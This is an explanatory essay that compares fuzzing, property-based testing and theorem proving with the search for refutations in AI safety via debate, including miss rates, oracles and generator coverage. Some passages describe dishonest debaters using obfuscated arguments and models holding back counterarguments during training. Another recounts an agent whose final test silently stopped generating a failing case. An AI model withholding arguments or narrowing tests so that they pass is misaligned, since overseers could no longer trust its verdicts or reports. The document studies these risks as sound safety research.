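# Counterexample search in fuzzing and theorem proving as a model for how AI debaters find refutations

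## How debate relies on finding refutations, and how fuzzers and provers search for them

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer or check on their own. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a judge decides which argued better, and both learn from that verdict as their reward. When one debater makes a false claim, the other must search for a refutation, which is a statement or object that shows the claim is false and that the judge can verify. If a refutation exists but the debater does not find it, the judge may well side with the false claim, and training then rewards the debater who made it.

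Software testers and logicians automated searches of this kind decades ago. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) traces it to a stormy night in 1988, when line noise got into one author's dial-up session with a Unix machine. Automated theorem proving is older. People in both fields also know a good deal about what their tools missed, because a bug or counterexample that escaped one search was often found later in another way. Debate training has little such history, so the older fields are a useful model for it.

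### The debate game and its assumption of optimal play

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning. After training, nobody needs to hold the debate, because the opening answer is what the user wanted.

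The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. It can stay short because a debater needs to find only one flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, much as a tester needs only one failing input.

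The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter for any particular setting, but they also give a mathematical analogy. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 when Alice wins and 0 when Bob wins. In a debate of two moves on a question q, Alice can force a win exactly when

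∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is a statement x that survives every reply y. More rounds add more alternating quantifiers. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe that class to be far larger than what the judge could decide alone.

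If Alice's x is a lie, the formula guarantees that some reply y defeats it, but Bob still has to find y. One of the paper's examples, which asks for the number of primes below 2ⁿ, shows this gap. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half has a wrong count, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after n rounds the dispute has shrunk to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. With optimal play, Bob always catches the lie.

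Alice can make up her counts, but Bob needs to know the true ones to point at the half that contains the error. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding them takes time that grows roughly as 2^(n/2), which is about 10³⁰ steps for 200-bit numbers. If Bob instead picks halves at random and Alice keeps the error in one half each time, Bob wins about once in 10⁶⁰ debates.

The paper's theorem grants the agents unlimited computing power, but the paper later concedes that no practical system can play optimally. Real agents would play only approximately optimally and sometimes miss arguments, and the paper offers only a hope that they would still try to be honest. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, also offers no guarantee that training reaches optimal play. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation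 with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the assumption of unbounded debaters too strong. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a learner may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists.

The 2018 paper's one experiment used an explicit search in place of trained debaters. An honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to the judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Both players chose moves by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, which no debater facing a human will have. Chance in the search still affected the result, as the honest player's figure was 87.7% before the researchers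 averaged over repeated runs. The remaining losses include images on which no honest play could have won and images on which the search missed the winning play, and the published figures do not separate the two.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

A fuzzer searches for inputs that refute a claim, roughly "this program does not crash". LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used example, connects to the software through a function that the tester writes. This function, called the harness, determines which part of the program receives the generated inputs. The fuzzer records which areas of the code each input reaches, known as coverage, and uses that record to choose what to try next.

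The following program, in ten lines of pseudo-code, crashes only on inputs that begin with "bad!".

```
function check(text):
    if character 1 is not "b":
        return
    if character 2 is not "a":
        return
    if character 3 is not "d":
        return
    if character 4 is not "!":
        return
    crash
```

A coverage-guided fuzzer would search it like this:

1. Start from a seed input that the tester supplies, here "good".
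2. Pick a stored input and mutate it by inserting, deleting or altering characters.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes, save the input as a finding.
5. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, store the input for further mutation. Otherwise throw it away.
6. Return to step 2.

The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, runs this loop on a six-line Python program with the same logic. The seed "good" fails the first check. A mutation then produces "bo", which reaches the second check, so the fuzzer stores it. It later stores "baof" and then "bad4u". The guided fuzzer reached the fourth check in 30,000 inputs. A second fuzzer with the same seed and mutations, but without step 5, passed only the first check in the same number of inputs.

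However, the fuzzer did not crash the program. According to the chapter's summary, it learns to produce "bad!", but the recorded run ends at "bad4u", one wrong character away. This is a miss, meaning that a refutation exists but the searcher did not find it within its budget.

SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of university course notes, gives the odds that four random bytes spell "bad!" as one in 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A search that gets feedback on each byte separately needs on the order of 4 × 256 tries, or about a thousand. Guidance is feedback that shows a search is getting closer before it succeeds.

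The difference also shows on real software. AFL++'s *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz*, which the maintainers of this open-source fuzzer now mark as outdated, compares strategies on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 265 edges (jumps from one block of code to another) and produced the first four bytes of a valid edit file. The guided method reached 2,597 edges and produced an edit file with four complete chunks. In a companion test that started from a valid file, the guided method found one crash and three simpler strategies found none. A tenfold gain in explored code therefore doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in bugs found.

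*The afl-fuzz approach*, AFL++'s manual page on the algorithm, defines a crash as any run in which the operating system sends the program a fatal signal. This test is the fuzzer's oracle, the check that decides whether a candidate is a real refutation. It is strict and takes little compute. The manual advises users to expect runs of days or weeks. The fuzzer continues until somebody stops it and never reports that the program has no bugs.

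### Property-based testing, proof search and model finding

Property-based testing replaces "does not crash" with a general claim that the programmer writes, such as "this sorting function returns the same elements it received, in order". A library such as QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes wrote for Haskell in 2000, draws random inputs, evaluates the claim on each, and shrinks any failing input to a smaller one that a person can read. Each failing input is a counterexample, a single concrete case that refutes the claim. The procedure that produces the inputs, called the generator, strongly affects whether testing finds a bug. If the sorting function wrongly drops duplicates, for example, only a list that contains a duplicate can expose the error. Lists of ten numbers drawn from 0 to 9 contain a duplicate more than 99.9% of the time, while lists of ten numbers drawn from all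 32-bit integers contain one about once in a hundred million.

An automated theorem prover searches for a derivation rather than a failing case. It takes axioms and a conjecture and applies rules of inference until it finds a proof or runs out of time. Many provers work by contradiction. Given "every student passed" and "Ann is a student", a prover can establish "Ann passed" by adding "Ann did not pass" and deriving a contradiction from the three statements. Logicians call that derivation a refutation, which can be confusing because it proves the conjecture true. To refute a claim in the sense used here, the prover has to prove the claim's negation. The oracle is a proof checker, a small program that verifies each step.

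Model finders search for a countermodel, a structure in which all the axioms hold and the conjecture fails. For example, the axioms might be those for a group (a set with an associative operation, an identity and inverses), and the conjecture might be the false claim that the order of multiplication never matters. A finite model finder looks for a multiplication table of a given size that satisfies the axioms but violates the conjecture, and tries the next size up if there is none. It finds the first one at size six, so a run limited to size five would have reported no countermodel. Such tools often translate the search into a satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Lechner and colleagues use the same kind of problem to explain how a weak judge can supervise a strong AI, since the judge can quickly check an assignment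 that may be hard to find.

### What corresponds to what

| Role | Debate | Fuzzing | Property-based testing | Proof search and model finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object under test | Claim | Program | Property of a program | Conjecture |
| Refutation | Statement that exposes the falsehood | Crashing input | Failing input | Proof of the negation, or countermodel |
| Oracle | Judge | Crash detector | The property, evaluated on the input | Proof checker, or evaluation of the formulas in the model |
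| Searcher | Opposing debater | Fuzzer | Testing library | Prover or model finder |
| Source of candidates | What the trained model tends to produce | Seeds and mutations | Generator | Inference rules, or structures of a given size |
| Budget | Turns, length and computation per turn | Executions or hours | Number of tests | Time, memory or maximum size |

In a debate about code, finding a refutation can be nearly the same task as fuzzing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate over a large code change in which the reviewing debater first names an input on which a function returns the wrong value, the kind of counterexample a fuzzer or testing library would produce. The coding debater traces the function on that input and defends the result. The reviewer disputes one call to a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs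 a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

The rest of the exchange has no counterpart in fuzzing, because nobody replies to a crash. In the notation above, a crashing input needs only one quantifier, "there exists x", while a refutation in a longer debate has to hold up against further replies. Bob therefore has to search for a first objection and good follow-ups, which are harder to find than one input.

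*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a debater searching for a refutation with a limited number of checks. Alice defends a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it, and she lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers are on Alice's list wrongly. A paper that Bob picks at random from the list therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of being a false entry. If he makes ten such picks and checks each one correctly, he misses every false entry at most about 6% of the time. If Alice instead lists 50 of 99 papers, a single false entry is enough to overturn the majority. One random pick finds that entry with probability 1/50, and Bob can rule out an error only by checking all 50. Li and colleagues change the rules so that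 Alice loses if she relies on an argument this delicate.

### The argument in four premises

The case for believing a claim that survived a debate then runs as follows.

1. A false claim has a refutation that the judge can check.
2. That refutation lies within what the debater can produce.
3. The debater's search reaches it within budget.
4. A long search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that the claim is true.

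Theorists usually make premise 1 true by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, define one class of problems as the yes-or-no questions for which the answer is "no" if and only if there is a proof of "no" that a procedure can verify within T steps while able to consult human judgement. Many programs and conjectures fit this definition. It is much less clear whether "Should we interview Eve?", a sample question from the 2018 paper, fits it.

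Premise 2 is about where candidates come from. A fuzzer that starts from letters and only inserts letters will never produce "bad!".

Premise 3 relied on the assumption of optimal play, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider it still unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computation. A dishonest debater can choose an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. A model might also hold back good counterarguments during training, which is why Buhl and colleagues call for exploration guarantees. Irving and colleagues also suggested that two agents that have both become honest may forget how to point out lies, for lack of practice, and lose when an opponent next lies.

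The fourth line is the conclusion of the other three, and its strength depends on how often they hold. Let p be the probability, before the debate, that the claim is false, and m the probability that the search misses when it is. If the judge never accepts a bogus refutation of a true claim, then after a search that finds nothing the probability that the claim is false is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

For p = 1/2, a miss rate of 10% lowers the probability that a surviving claim is false from 50% to about 9%. A miss rate of 90% lowers it only to 47%, so the judge learns almost nothing from the debate. Suppose that premise 1 holds for nine in ten false claims, premise 2 for nine in ten of those, and premise 3 for nine in ten of what remains. The search then catches 73% of false claims, and a surviving claim is still false with probability 21%. More searching by the same debater improves only the rate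 for premise 3, and even a perfect rate there would leave that probability at 16%.

Testers use residual risk to measure what a fruitless search may have missed. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines it as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug, and holds that some risk always remains. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* shows how to estimate it for a campaign that has found no bugs. But the next input comes from the same fuzzer as the earlier ones, so a low estimate depends on the fuzzer as much as on the program. According to Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, after a sophisticated fuzzer has run for millions of iterations and the product looks clean, someone often finds many new bugs the next day with five lines of Python.

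## Refutations that exist but cannot be recognised or reached

A search refutes a false claim only if a refutation exists, the oracle would recognise it, the generator can produce it, and the search finds it in time. The first premise above combined existence and recognition by requiring a refutation that the judge can check, but testers treat them as separate problems with separate remedies. If the oracle can't detect some kind of bug, or no generated input reaches the faulty code, a fuzzer can run for years without reporting the bug.

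Heartbleed is an example of both problems. This flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, let attackers read parts of a server's memory. It shipped in March 2012 and became public only in April 2014.

### Bugs that raise no alarm

Heartbleed made a server read past the end of a buffer, a block of memory reserved for some data. Most such reads don't crash the program. It reads whatever is in the neighbouring memory and continues, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes could send the attack and record a normal run.

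AddressSanitizer, a feature of the two main open-source C compilers, makes such errors visible. It surrounds every buffer with forbidden bytes and adds a check before each memory access. An access that touches a forbidden byte stops the program with an error report, which the fuzzer registers as a crash. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) cites a slowdown of about 1.8 times, against about 20 times for the older tool Valgrind. The difference matters when a fuzzer runs a program millions of times. On the OpenSSL version vulnerable to Heartbleed, AddressSanitizer reported a 32,768-byte read that ran past the end of a 17,736-byte block. It still misses some errors, such as an access that jumps over the forbidden bytes and lands in another live buffer.

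Shellshock, a 2014 flaw in the Unix command shell Bash, involved no illegal memory access. Bash could import functions from environment variables, and it also executed any commands that followed the function's definition. Some web servers copied text from visitors into such variables, so a visitor could run commands on the server. Bash was running its code as written, so neither a crash detector nor AddressSanitizer had anything to report. According to SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, fuzzing missed Heartbleed because of the harness, Shellshock because of the type of vulnerability, and a flaw in the image library libwebp because its trigger was very improbable. Fuzzing can still help with bugs like Shellshock. As Böck notes, Michal Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, used it later in 2014 to find two variants.

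Testers can also extend a fuzzer to recognise more kinds of bugs. Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) presents SystemSan, a detector for bugs that let an attacker run arbitrary commands. Google added it to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, where SystemSan exposed a flaw in TinyGLTF, a library that loads 3D models. TinyGLTF passed file paths through a function that also executes any command written between backticks, so a model file could carry commands. Without SystemSan, the inputs that exposed this flaw would have looked harmless.

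### Oracles for wrong answers

An illegal memory access is an error in any program, but whether an answer is wrong depends on what the program should have computed. Naziri, Qin and colleagues filed 180 bug reports on ten large programs in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026). Of these, 24 concerned crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a crash detector would have missed.

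When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can still compare two answers. A differential test runs the same input through two independent implementations and checks whether their outputs differ. A metamorphic test runs one program on two related inputs whose outputs must stand in a known relation, such as sin(π − x) = sin(x). The Fuzzing Project used such comparisons on OpenSSL's arithmetic for very large numbers. Squaring a number must give the same result as multiplying it by itself, so a mismatch exposes a bug in the squaring function. A comparison with another library, libgcrypt, exposed a bug in modular exponentiation. The tester only needs to add a line of code that aborts the program when the results differ, because the fuzzer already detects aborts.

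One test that Naziri and colleagues describe does the same for PostgreSQL, a database server. It calls the function under test to get the n-th value in a range of rows, and a second function to get the full list of values in that range. For one unusual range, the list had a first value but the function under test returned nothing.

Comparing two implementations doesn't reveal a mistake that both make, and when they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. Many oracles also check only part of the intended behaviour. For example, a test that only checks whether a sorting function's output is in order will pass a function that loses half the elements. In other cases, the program never displays the behaviour being tested. Naziri and colleagues give the example of cronie, which runs scheduled jobs on Unix machines. Its manual explains which lines of a configuration file are settings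 and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't print how it read a given line. A test got around this by putting 1,000 settings, the maximum, before the line, so an error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting.

A proof checker is much stricter. Unless it has a bug, it accepts only proofs that establish the formal statement. But somebody has to translate the original claim into that statement, and the checker cannot check whether the translation matches what they meant. Suppose a programmer states that a sorting function "returns a list in ascending order". A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. A mistranslation can also produce a bogus refutation. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. If someone writes a − b + b =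 a for natural numbers but has ordinary subtraction in mind, a = 3 and b = 5 refute the formal statement but not the claim they meant.

Informal tests have the same weakness. If the code applies a wrong rule consistently, every test derived from that code will pass. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two testing agents on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One testing agent derived its properties from the code, and the other started from the requirements. Of 169 distinct candidate bugs, both agents found 70, the requirements-based agent alone found 56, and the code-based agent alone found 43. A language model decided which failures counted as bugs, and the agents' prompts also differed, so the source of the properties may not explain the whole split. Still, the types of bugs fit that explanation. Errors of logic or program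 state made up 61% of the bugs that only the requirements-based agent found, but 31% of those that only the code-based agent found. Nearly half of the latter involved badly handled input, which a tester can often notice without knowing what the product is for.

### How generators leave inputs out

In property-based testing, the programmer usually writes the generator. QuickCheck and its Python counterpart Hypothesis supply ready-made generators for numbers, text and lists, which the programmer combines into a generator for the inputs they need. By default, Hypothesis tests each property on 100 inputs. Many properties have a precondition, and the library discards any input that violates it and draws another.

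Discarding invalid inputs changes which inputs a test tries. The obvious way to test that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves it sorted is to generate random lists and discard the unsorted ones. A list of n different numbers in random order is sorted with probability 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two numbers and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. If all lengths from 0 to 10 are equally likely, about a quarter of the lists survive, and 92% of the survivors have at most two elements. Only about 1 in 270 survivors has five or more, so a run that accepts 100 lists has a 31% chance of including any that long. The test can easily miss a bug that appears only in longer lists, even though the library reports 100 passed tests. Sorting each random list before the test avoids the problem.

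For complicated inputs, such as programs that have to compile, a fix is much harder to write. According to *We've Got You Covered* (2025), a generator that is too narrow misses valid inputs, and one that is too permissive wastes time on inputs that the library discards. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Cedar, a language for access rules, needed about six months to write a working draft of their generator, about 5,400 lines of code, and have had to maintain it ever since.

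Existing tools can prove that a generator produces only valid inputs and could produce any of them. Ng and colleagues show why that is too weak. One of their generators returns 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself and adds 1. It therefore produces each number n with probability

1/2^(n+1).

The generator can produce any natural number, but the chance of a number above 30 is 1/2³¹, or about one in two billion. Another generator produces heaps, a type of tree, and half of them are empty. The Lean library Basalt lets programmers prove facts about these probabilities. Sampling alone cannot show whether a value that never appears is impossible or merely rare.

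Reweighting a generator's random choices can make rare inputs much more likely. Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Random Generators*, did this automatically to make the outputs both valid and varied, and the tuned generators found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster. But an input with probability zero remains out of reach, however long the test runs, until somebody changes the generator itself.

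Some tests can't detect certain bugs because of how they are designed. The PostgreSQL test discards every query that the server rejects, because a randomly built query may be invalid. Naziri and colleagues point out that the test therefore can't detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid query. One of their compiler tests discards programs that fail to compile, so it likewise misses valid programs that the compiler wrongly rejects.

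### Language models that write the tests

Language models can now write the property, the generator and the oracle. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports, and the researchers judged 56% of a sample of 50 to be valid. They drew the sample from the 80% of reports that the model had rated highest, so the share among all reports may be lower. One valid report showed that NumPy, a numerical library, could return negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values. The agent also reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a weekday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar.

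These figures measure false alarms. Missed bugs are hard to count in real software, so Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 known bugs in 40 Python libraries for *PBT-Bench*. They designed the bugs so that generic random inputs almost never trigger them. An agent has to learn from the documentation which inputs matter and write a generator that favours them. When instructed to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Shukla and colleagues later ran their two agents on the benchmark with the newer Claude Opus 5, and the agents found 88% and 85%.

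An agent can also narrow the search on purpose. Maaz and colleagues wrote a prompt, later reused by Naziri and colleagues, that instructs the agent to prefer a generator that misses some valid inputs over one that produces invalid ones. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. In one session on PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the agent found and reported a failure when it called a function with no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated such calls, so anyone who later reran only that test would have seen it pass.

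### Bugs that the search could not reach

The harness can exclude far more than a generator does. In 2014, AFL could feed a program only files, while Heartbleed lay in code that handles network messages. Böck wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL set up a connection in memory and a file could replace any of their messages. With this harness and AddressSanitizer, AFL found Heartbleed after about six hours. Without AddressSanitizer, AFL would probably have missed the bug, since the faulty read seldom causes a crash. Böck knew the bug was there, although he tried not to use what he knew about it, and he doubts that the AFL of early 2014 could have found it easily. The company Codenomicon found it at the time with a fuzzer built for this protocol, and Neel Mehta of Google also found it.

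Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 in response to Heartbleed, but a standing service has exclusions of its own. Google Project Zero describes one in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero built with Google DeepMind, found that this one-line query could corrupt memory:

```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite represents the row's identifier as column −1, and the code behind `generate_series` used that number to calculate an array position that fell before the array's start. The OSS-Fuzz harness did not include the `generate_series` extension, and a second harness contained an older version of the function without the bug, so no amount of fuzzing with either could have exposed it.

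The researchers then ran AFL on a version that did contain the bug, with starting inputs that included both `generate_series` and `rowid`. It found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. The harness was no longer the obstacle, since the fuzzer could have produced the query but didn't do so in that time. The researchers concluded that code coverage was a poor guide to this bug. Big Sleep was also better placed to detect the bug than an ordinary user, because its copy of SQLite included the developers' debugging checks, one of which stopped the program at the bad position. Release versions leave that check out and go on to overwrite part of a pointer.

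Sometimes the exclusion covers a whole library. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* discusses Evince, long the default document viewer on Ubuntu Linux. Evince uses the library Poppler for PDF files and DjVuLibre for DjVu, an older format for scanned pages. OSS-Fuzz had 16 fuzzers for Poppler, which together executed about 60% of its code, but the build left out DjVuLibre. A critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre let an attacker take over a machine once the victim opened a malicious file. New vulnerabilities also turned up in Exiv2, a library that reads and writes image metadata, after more than three years in OSS-Fuzz. GitHub attributes this to a habit of fuzzing the code that reads files and neglecting the code that writes them.

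Fuzzers also miss bugs because they limit the size of each input and the length of each run. An overflow in libxml2, a library for XML files, needs an input of more than 2 GB, while AFL caps inputs at about 1 MB. Poppler counted how many parts of the program were using an object, but the counter returned to zero after 2³² increments, and the program could then free memory it still needed. GitHub's demonstration took 12 hours to trigger this, while fuzzers typically stop a run after 1 to 10 milliseconds. Testers can raise the limits, but at 12 hours per run a processor core would try only two inputs a day.

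A harness that once worked can also stop working. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2025) found that most harnesses in OSS-Fuzz hold up well over time. But curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, was fuzzed ineffectively for about a year after one of its dependencies, OpenSSL, stopped building. Some of curl's other harnesses still worked, so the build as a whole did not fail. The researchers found 28 projects whose harnesses appeared ineffective, and suspected that some maintainers did not know.

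AI tools for finding bugs also have this problem. Evron (2026) found in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* that some of them silently drop code before the language model reads it. The user receives the same clean report as when the model has read the code and found nothing wrong.

### Exclusions in debate

Limits on turns and length in debate work like a fuzzer's caps. In the 2018 example about counting primes, each round halves the disputed range, so a dispute over 200-bit numbers needs 200 rounds. If the rules stop the debate after 150, the remaining range contains 2⁵⁰ numbers, about a quadrillion, and the judge has no single number to test. Bob may have pointed to the correct half every time and still have no refutation that the judge can check. A higher limit would help, but longer debates take more resources to run and judge, so fewer can be run on the same budget.

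A correct objection that the judge cannot follow is like a Heartbleed attack without AddressSanitizer. The refutation is in the transcript but doesn't affect the verdict. This does more lasting damage in debate than in fuzzing, because the judge's verdict is also the debater's reward. A fuzzer will keep producing inputs that trigger a silent bug, and a tester who later adds a better detector will catch them. But a debater who loses with a certain type of objection learns to stop making it, so a better judge introduced after training may never see it.

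One remedy is for the debater to reduce the objection to a smaller question the judge can check, as in the code-review debate described earlier, where the dispute came down to a version number. The judge also needs to be sure that answering this smaller question settles the original one. Otherwise the debate has the same weakness as a correct proof of the wrong statement.

The questions used in training are also a generator. If none of them involve drug interactions, for example, the debaters get no practice at finding errors there. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible sentence some probability, so in principle it could always produce the right objection, just as Ng and colleagues' generator could produce every number above 30. Developers may unintentionally widen the gap in the training questions, because they need reliable verdicts and this favours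 questions whose answers people can check. A training set chosen this way would leave out the questions that people can't check, which are the ones debate is meant for.

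## Search methods guaranteed to find a refutation eventually

A search method is complete if it eventually finds a refutation whenever one exists. The crudest complete method is to try every candidate in order. In the earlier fuzzing example, a program that tries every one-character text, then every two-character text and so on, will reach "bad!" within about 4.3 billion attempts, without seeds or mutations. Each extra character in the trigger multiplies the work by 256. The program would still find a 20-character trigger eventually, but it could take about 10⁴⁸ attempts.

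Theorem provers offer the same kind of guarantee for a much wider range of claims, and logicians have worked out exactly what it covers.

### Resolution and the empty clause

Resolution, a method that John Alan Robinson published in 1965, works on clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". To prove a conjecture, the prover negates it, turns the premises and the negated conjecture into clauses, and derives new clauses from them. It stops when it derives the empty clause, which contains no statements and so cannot be true.

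Suppose somebody claims that Mia's boss is not on a building's register. To refute this, the prover takes "Mia's boss is on the register" as its conjecture. Negating the conjecture gives back the original claim, which becomes clause 4:

1. Mia has a key.
2. x has no key, or x's boss has a key.
3. x has no key, or x is on the register.
4. Mia's boss is not on the register.

Here x can be anyone, so clause 2 is the rule "if you have a key, so does your boss" rewritten with "or". A resolution step takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, cancels that pair and joins whatever remains:

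5. Mia's boss has a key (from 1 and 2, with Mia as x).
6. Mia's boss is on the register (from 3 and 5, with Mia's boss as x).
7. The empty clause (from 4 and 6).

The four original clauses therefore cannot all be true, and anyone who accepts the first three must reject the claim.

Resolution, together with a rule that merges duplicate statements within a clause, is refutation-complete. *Induction and Skolemization in saturation theorem proving* (2021) defines this to mean that the empty clause can be derived whenever the starting clauses are inconsistent. According to *Getting Saturated with Induction* (2024), superposition, the method most provers now use for problems with equations, is also refutation-complete.

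The prover must also eventually take the steps the refutation needs. In the example, it could keep applying clause 2 to its newest result, deriving that the boss of Mia's boss has a key, then that person's boss, and so on forever, without ever using clause 3. A fair search never postpones a useful step indefinitely, which rules this out. *Partial Redundancy in Saturation* (2025) states its completeness theorem only for fair searches. In practice, provers favour short clauses, which tend to be more useful, but take the oldest waiting clause at regular intervals.

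### When no refutation exists

If clause 4 is changed to "Tom is not on the register", there is no contradiction to find, because Tom does not appear in the premises. A prover that makes every possible step will still keep deriving keys for higher and higher bosses, and a user watching it cannot tell whether it will finish in another hour or never stop.

Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable. A program can confirm every conjecture that follows from its premises, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can also correctly identify every conjecture that doesn't. It follows that no program can calculate, for every set of starting clauses, a limit on the length of the shortest derivation. If one could, a prover could search up to that limit and safely answer "no" if it has found no derivation.

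A prover sometimes runs out of new inferences to make. *Case Study* (Janota, Rawson and Schulz, 2026) explains that if a complete prover has derived everything that could add anything new and has found no contradiction, then there is none. A fuzzer has no comparable point at which its search is complete.

### Searching for a countermodel

A countermodel can also show that a conjecture doesn't follow from the premises. For "Tom is on the register", two people are enough, Mia and Tom. Each is their own boss, only Mia has a key, and only Mia is on the register. The premises hold but the conjecture is false, which refutes the claim that Tom must be on the register.

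Finite model finders automate this search, one size at a time. *Finding Finite Models in Multi-Sorted First Order Logic* (2016) describes how Paradox does this. For each size, it writes a formula in true-or-false variables that has a solution exactly when a countermodel of that size exists. For a multiplication table, one variable can stand for "a times b is c", so a table for ten elements needs 1,000 variables. William McCune's early versions of Mace also translated problems this way. McCune explains in *Mace4 Reference Manual and Guide* that the translation grew too large for complicated formulas, so Mace4 works on the equations directly. He recommends running Mace4 alongside a prover, so that one program searches for a countermodel while the other searches for a proof.

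Nitpick searches for countermodels in Isabelle, a program in which people write machine-checked proofs. Blanchette and Nipkow cite anecdotal evidence in *Nitpick* that most "theorems" are false when people first enter them into such programs, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption. Finding a countermodel quickly saves the user from trying to prove a false statement.

Search time grows steeply with the size of the table. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a table that satisfies one equation and violates another. Mace4 ruled out size 10 in 2.5 minutes but had not finished size 11 after seven hours. The researchers then derived extra conditions that any finite solution must satisfy, and with these Mace4 ruled out size 11 in under a second. The smallest solution has size 15. Before they found these conditions, the researchers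 had used theory to construct one of size 232.

### Claims with only infinite countermodels

A finder that tries every size will eventually find any finite countermodel, but some false claims have only infinite ones. One example is the claim "if a function never gives two inputs the same output, then every element is an output". This is true in a finite set, since n inputs give n different outputs, which use up all the elements. It fails for the function "add one" on the whole numbers from 0 up, because 0 is never an output. A finite model finder could run forever without refuting the claim.

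The Equational Theories Project shows how often this happens in one part of algebra. Its participants took 4,694 short equations about a single operation ◇ and settled, for every pair, whether the first implies the second. About 13.9 million of the 22 million implications are false, and at least 820 of those hold in every finite set. For example, the equation

x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)

does not imply

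x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x.

Under the first equation, multiplying x by z on the right, y on the left, z on the right and y on the left returns x. In a finite set each of these multiplications must be reversible, so the cycle can start one step later, and setting y and z equal to x then gives the second equation. On the integers, the operation x ◇ y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊y/2⌋ is y/2 rounded down, satisfies the first equation but not the second, whose right-hand side is 0 when x = 1.

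About one in 17,000 false implications in the project was of this type, and the proportion varies by field. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) reports a finite counterexample for every false implication in its survey of quasigroups, whose operations obey stricter rules.

Finite search works less well on slightly longer equations. The project left 96 equations with five operations that no finite set of two or more elements satisfies, and nobody knew whether an infinite set did. In *Trace-Tree Magmas*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for infinite structures that have a finite description. The elements are trees, the product of two trees is normally the pair of them, and a finite set of rules lists the exceptions. They found such structures for 28 equations that had no published answer, and the proof checker Lean accepted all of them. Three established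 provers, with two minutes per equation, settled none of the 28. Extra time may not have helped much. In an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, giving a set of provers twenty times the budget raised the share of 4,141 equations they resolved from 2.2% to 2.8%.

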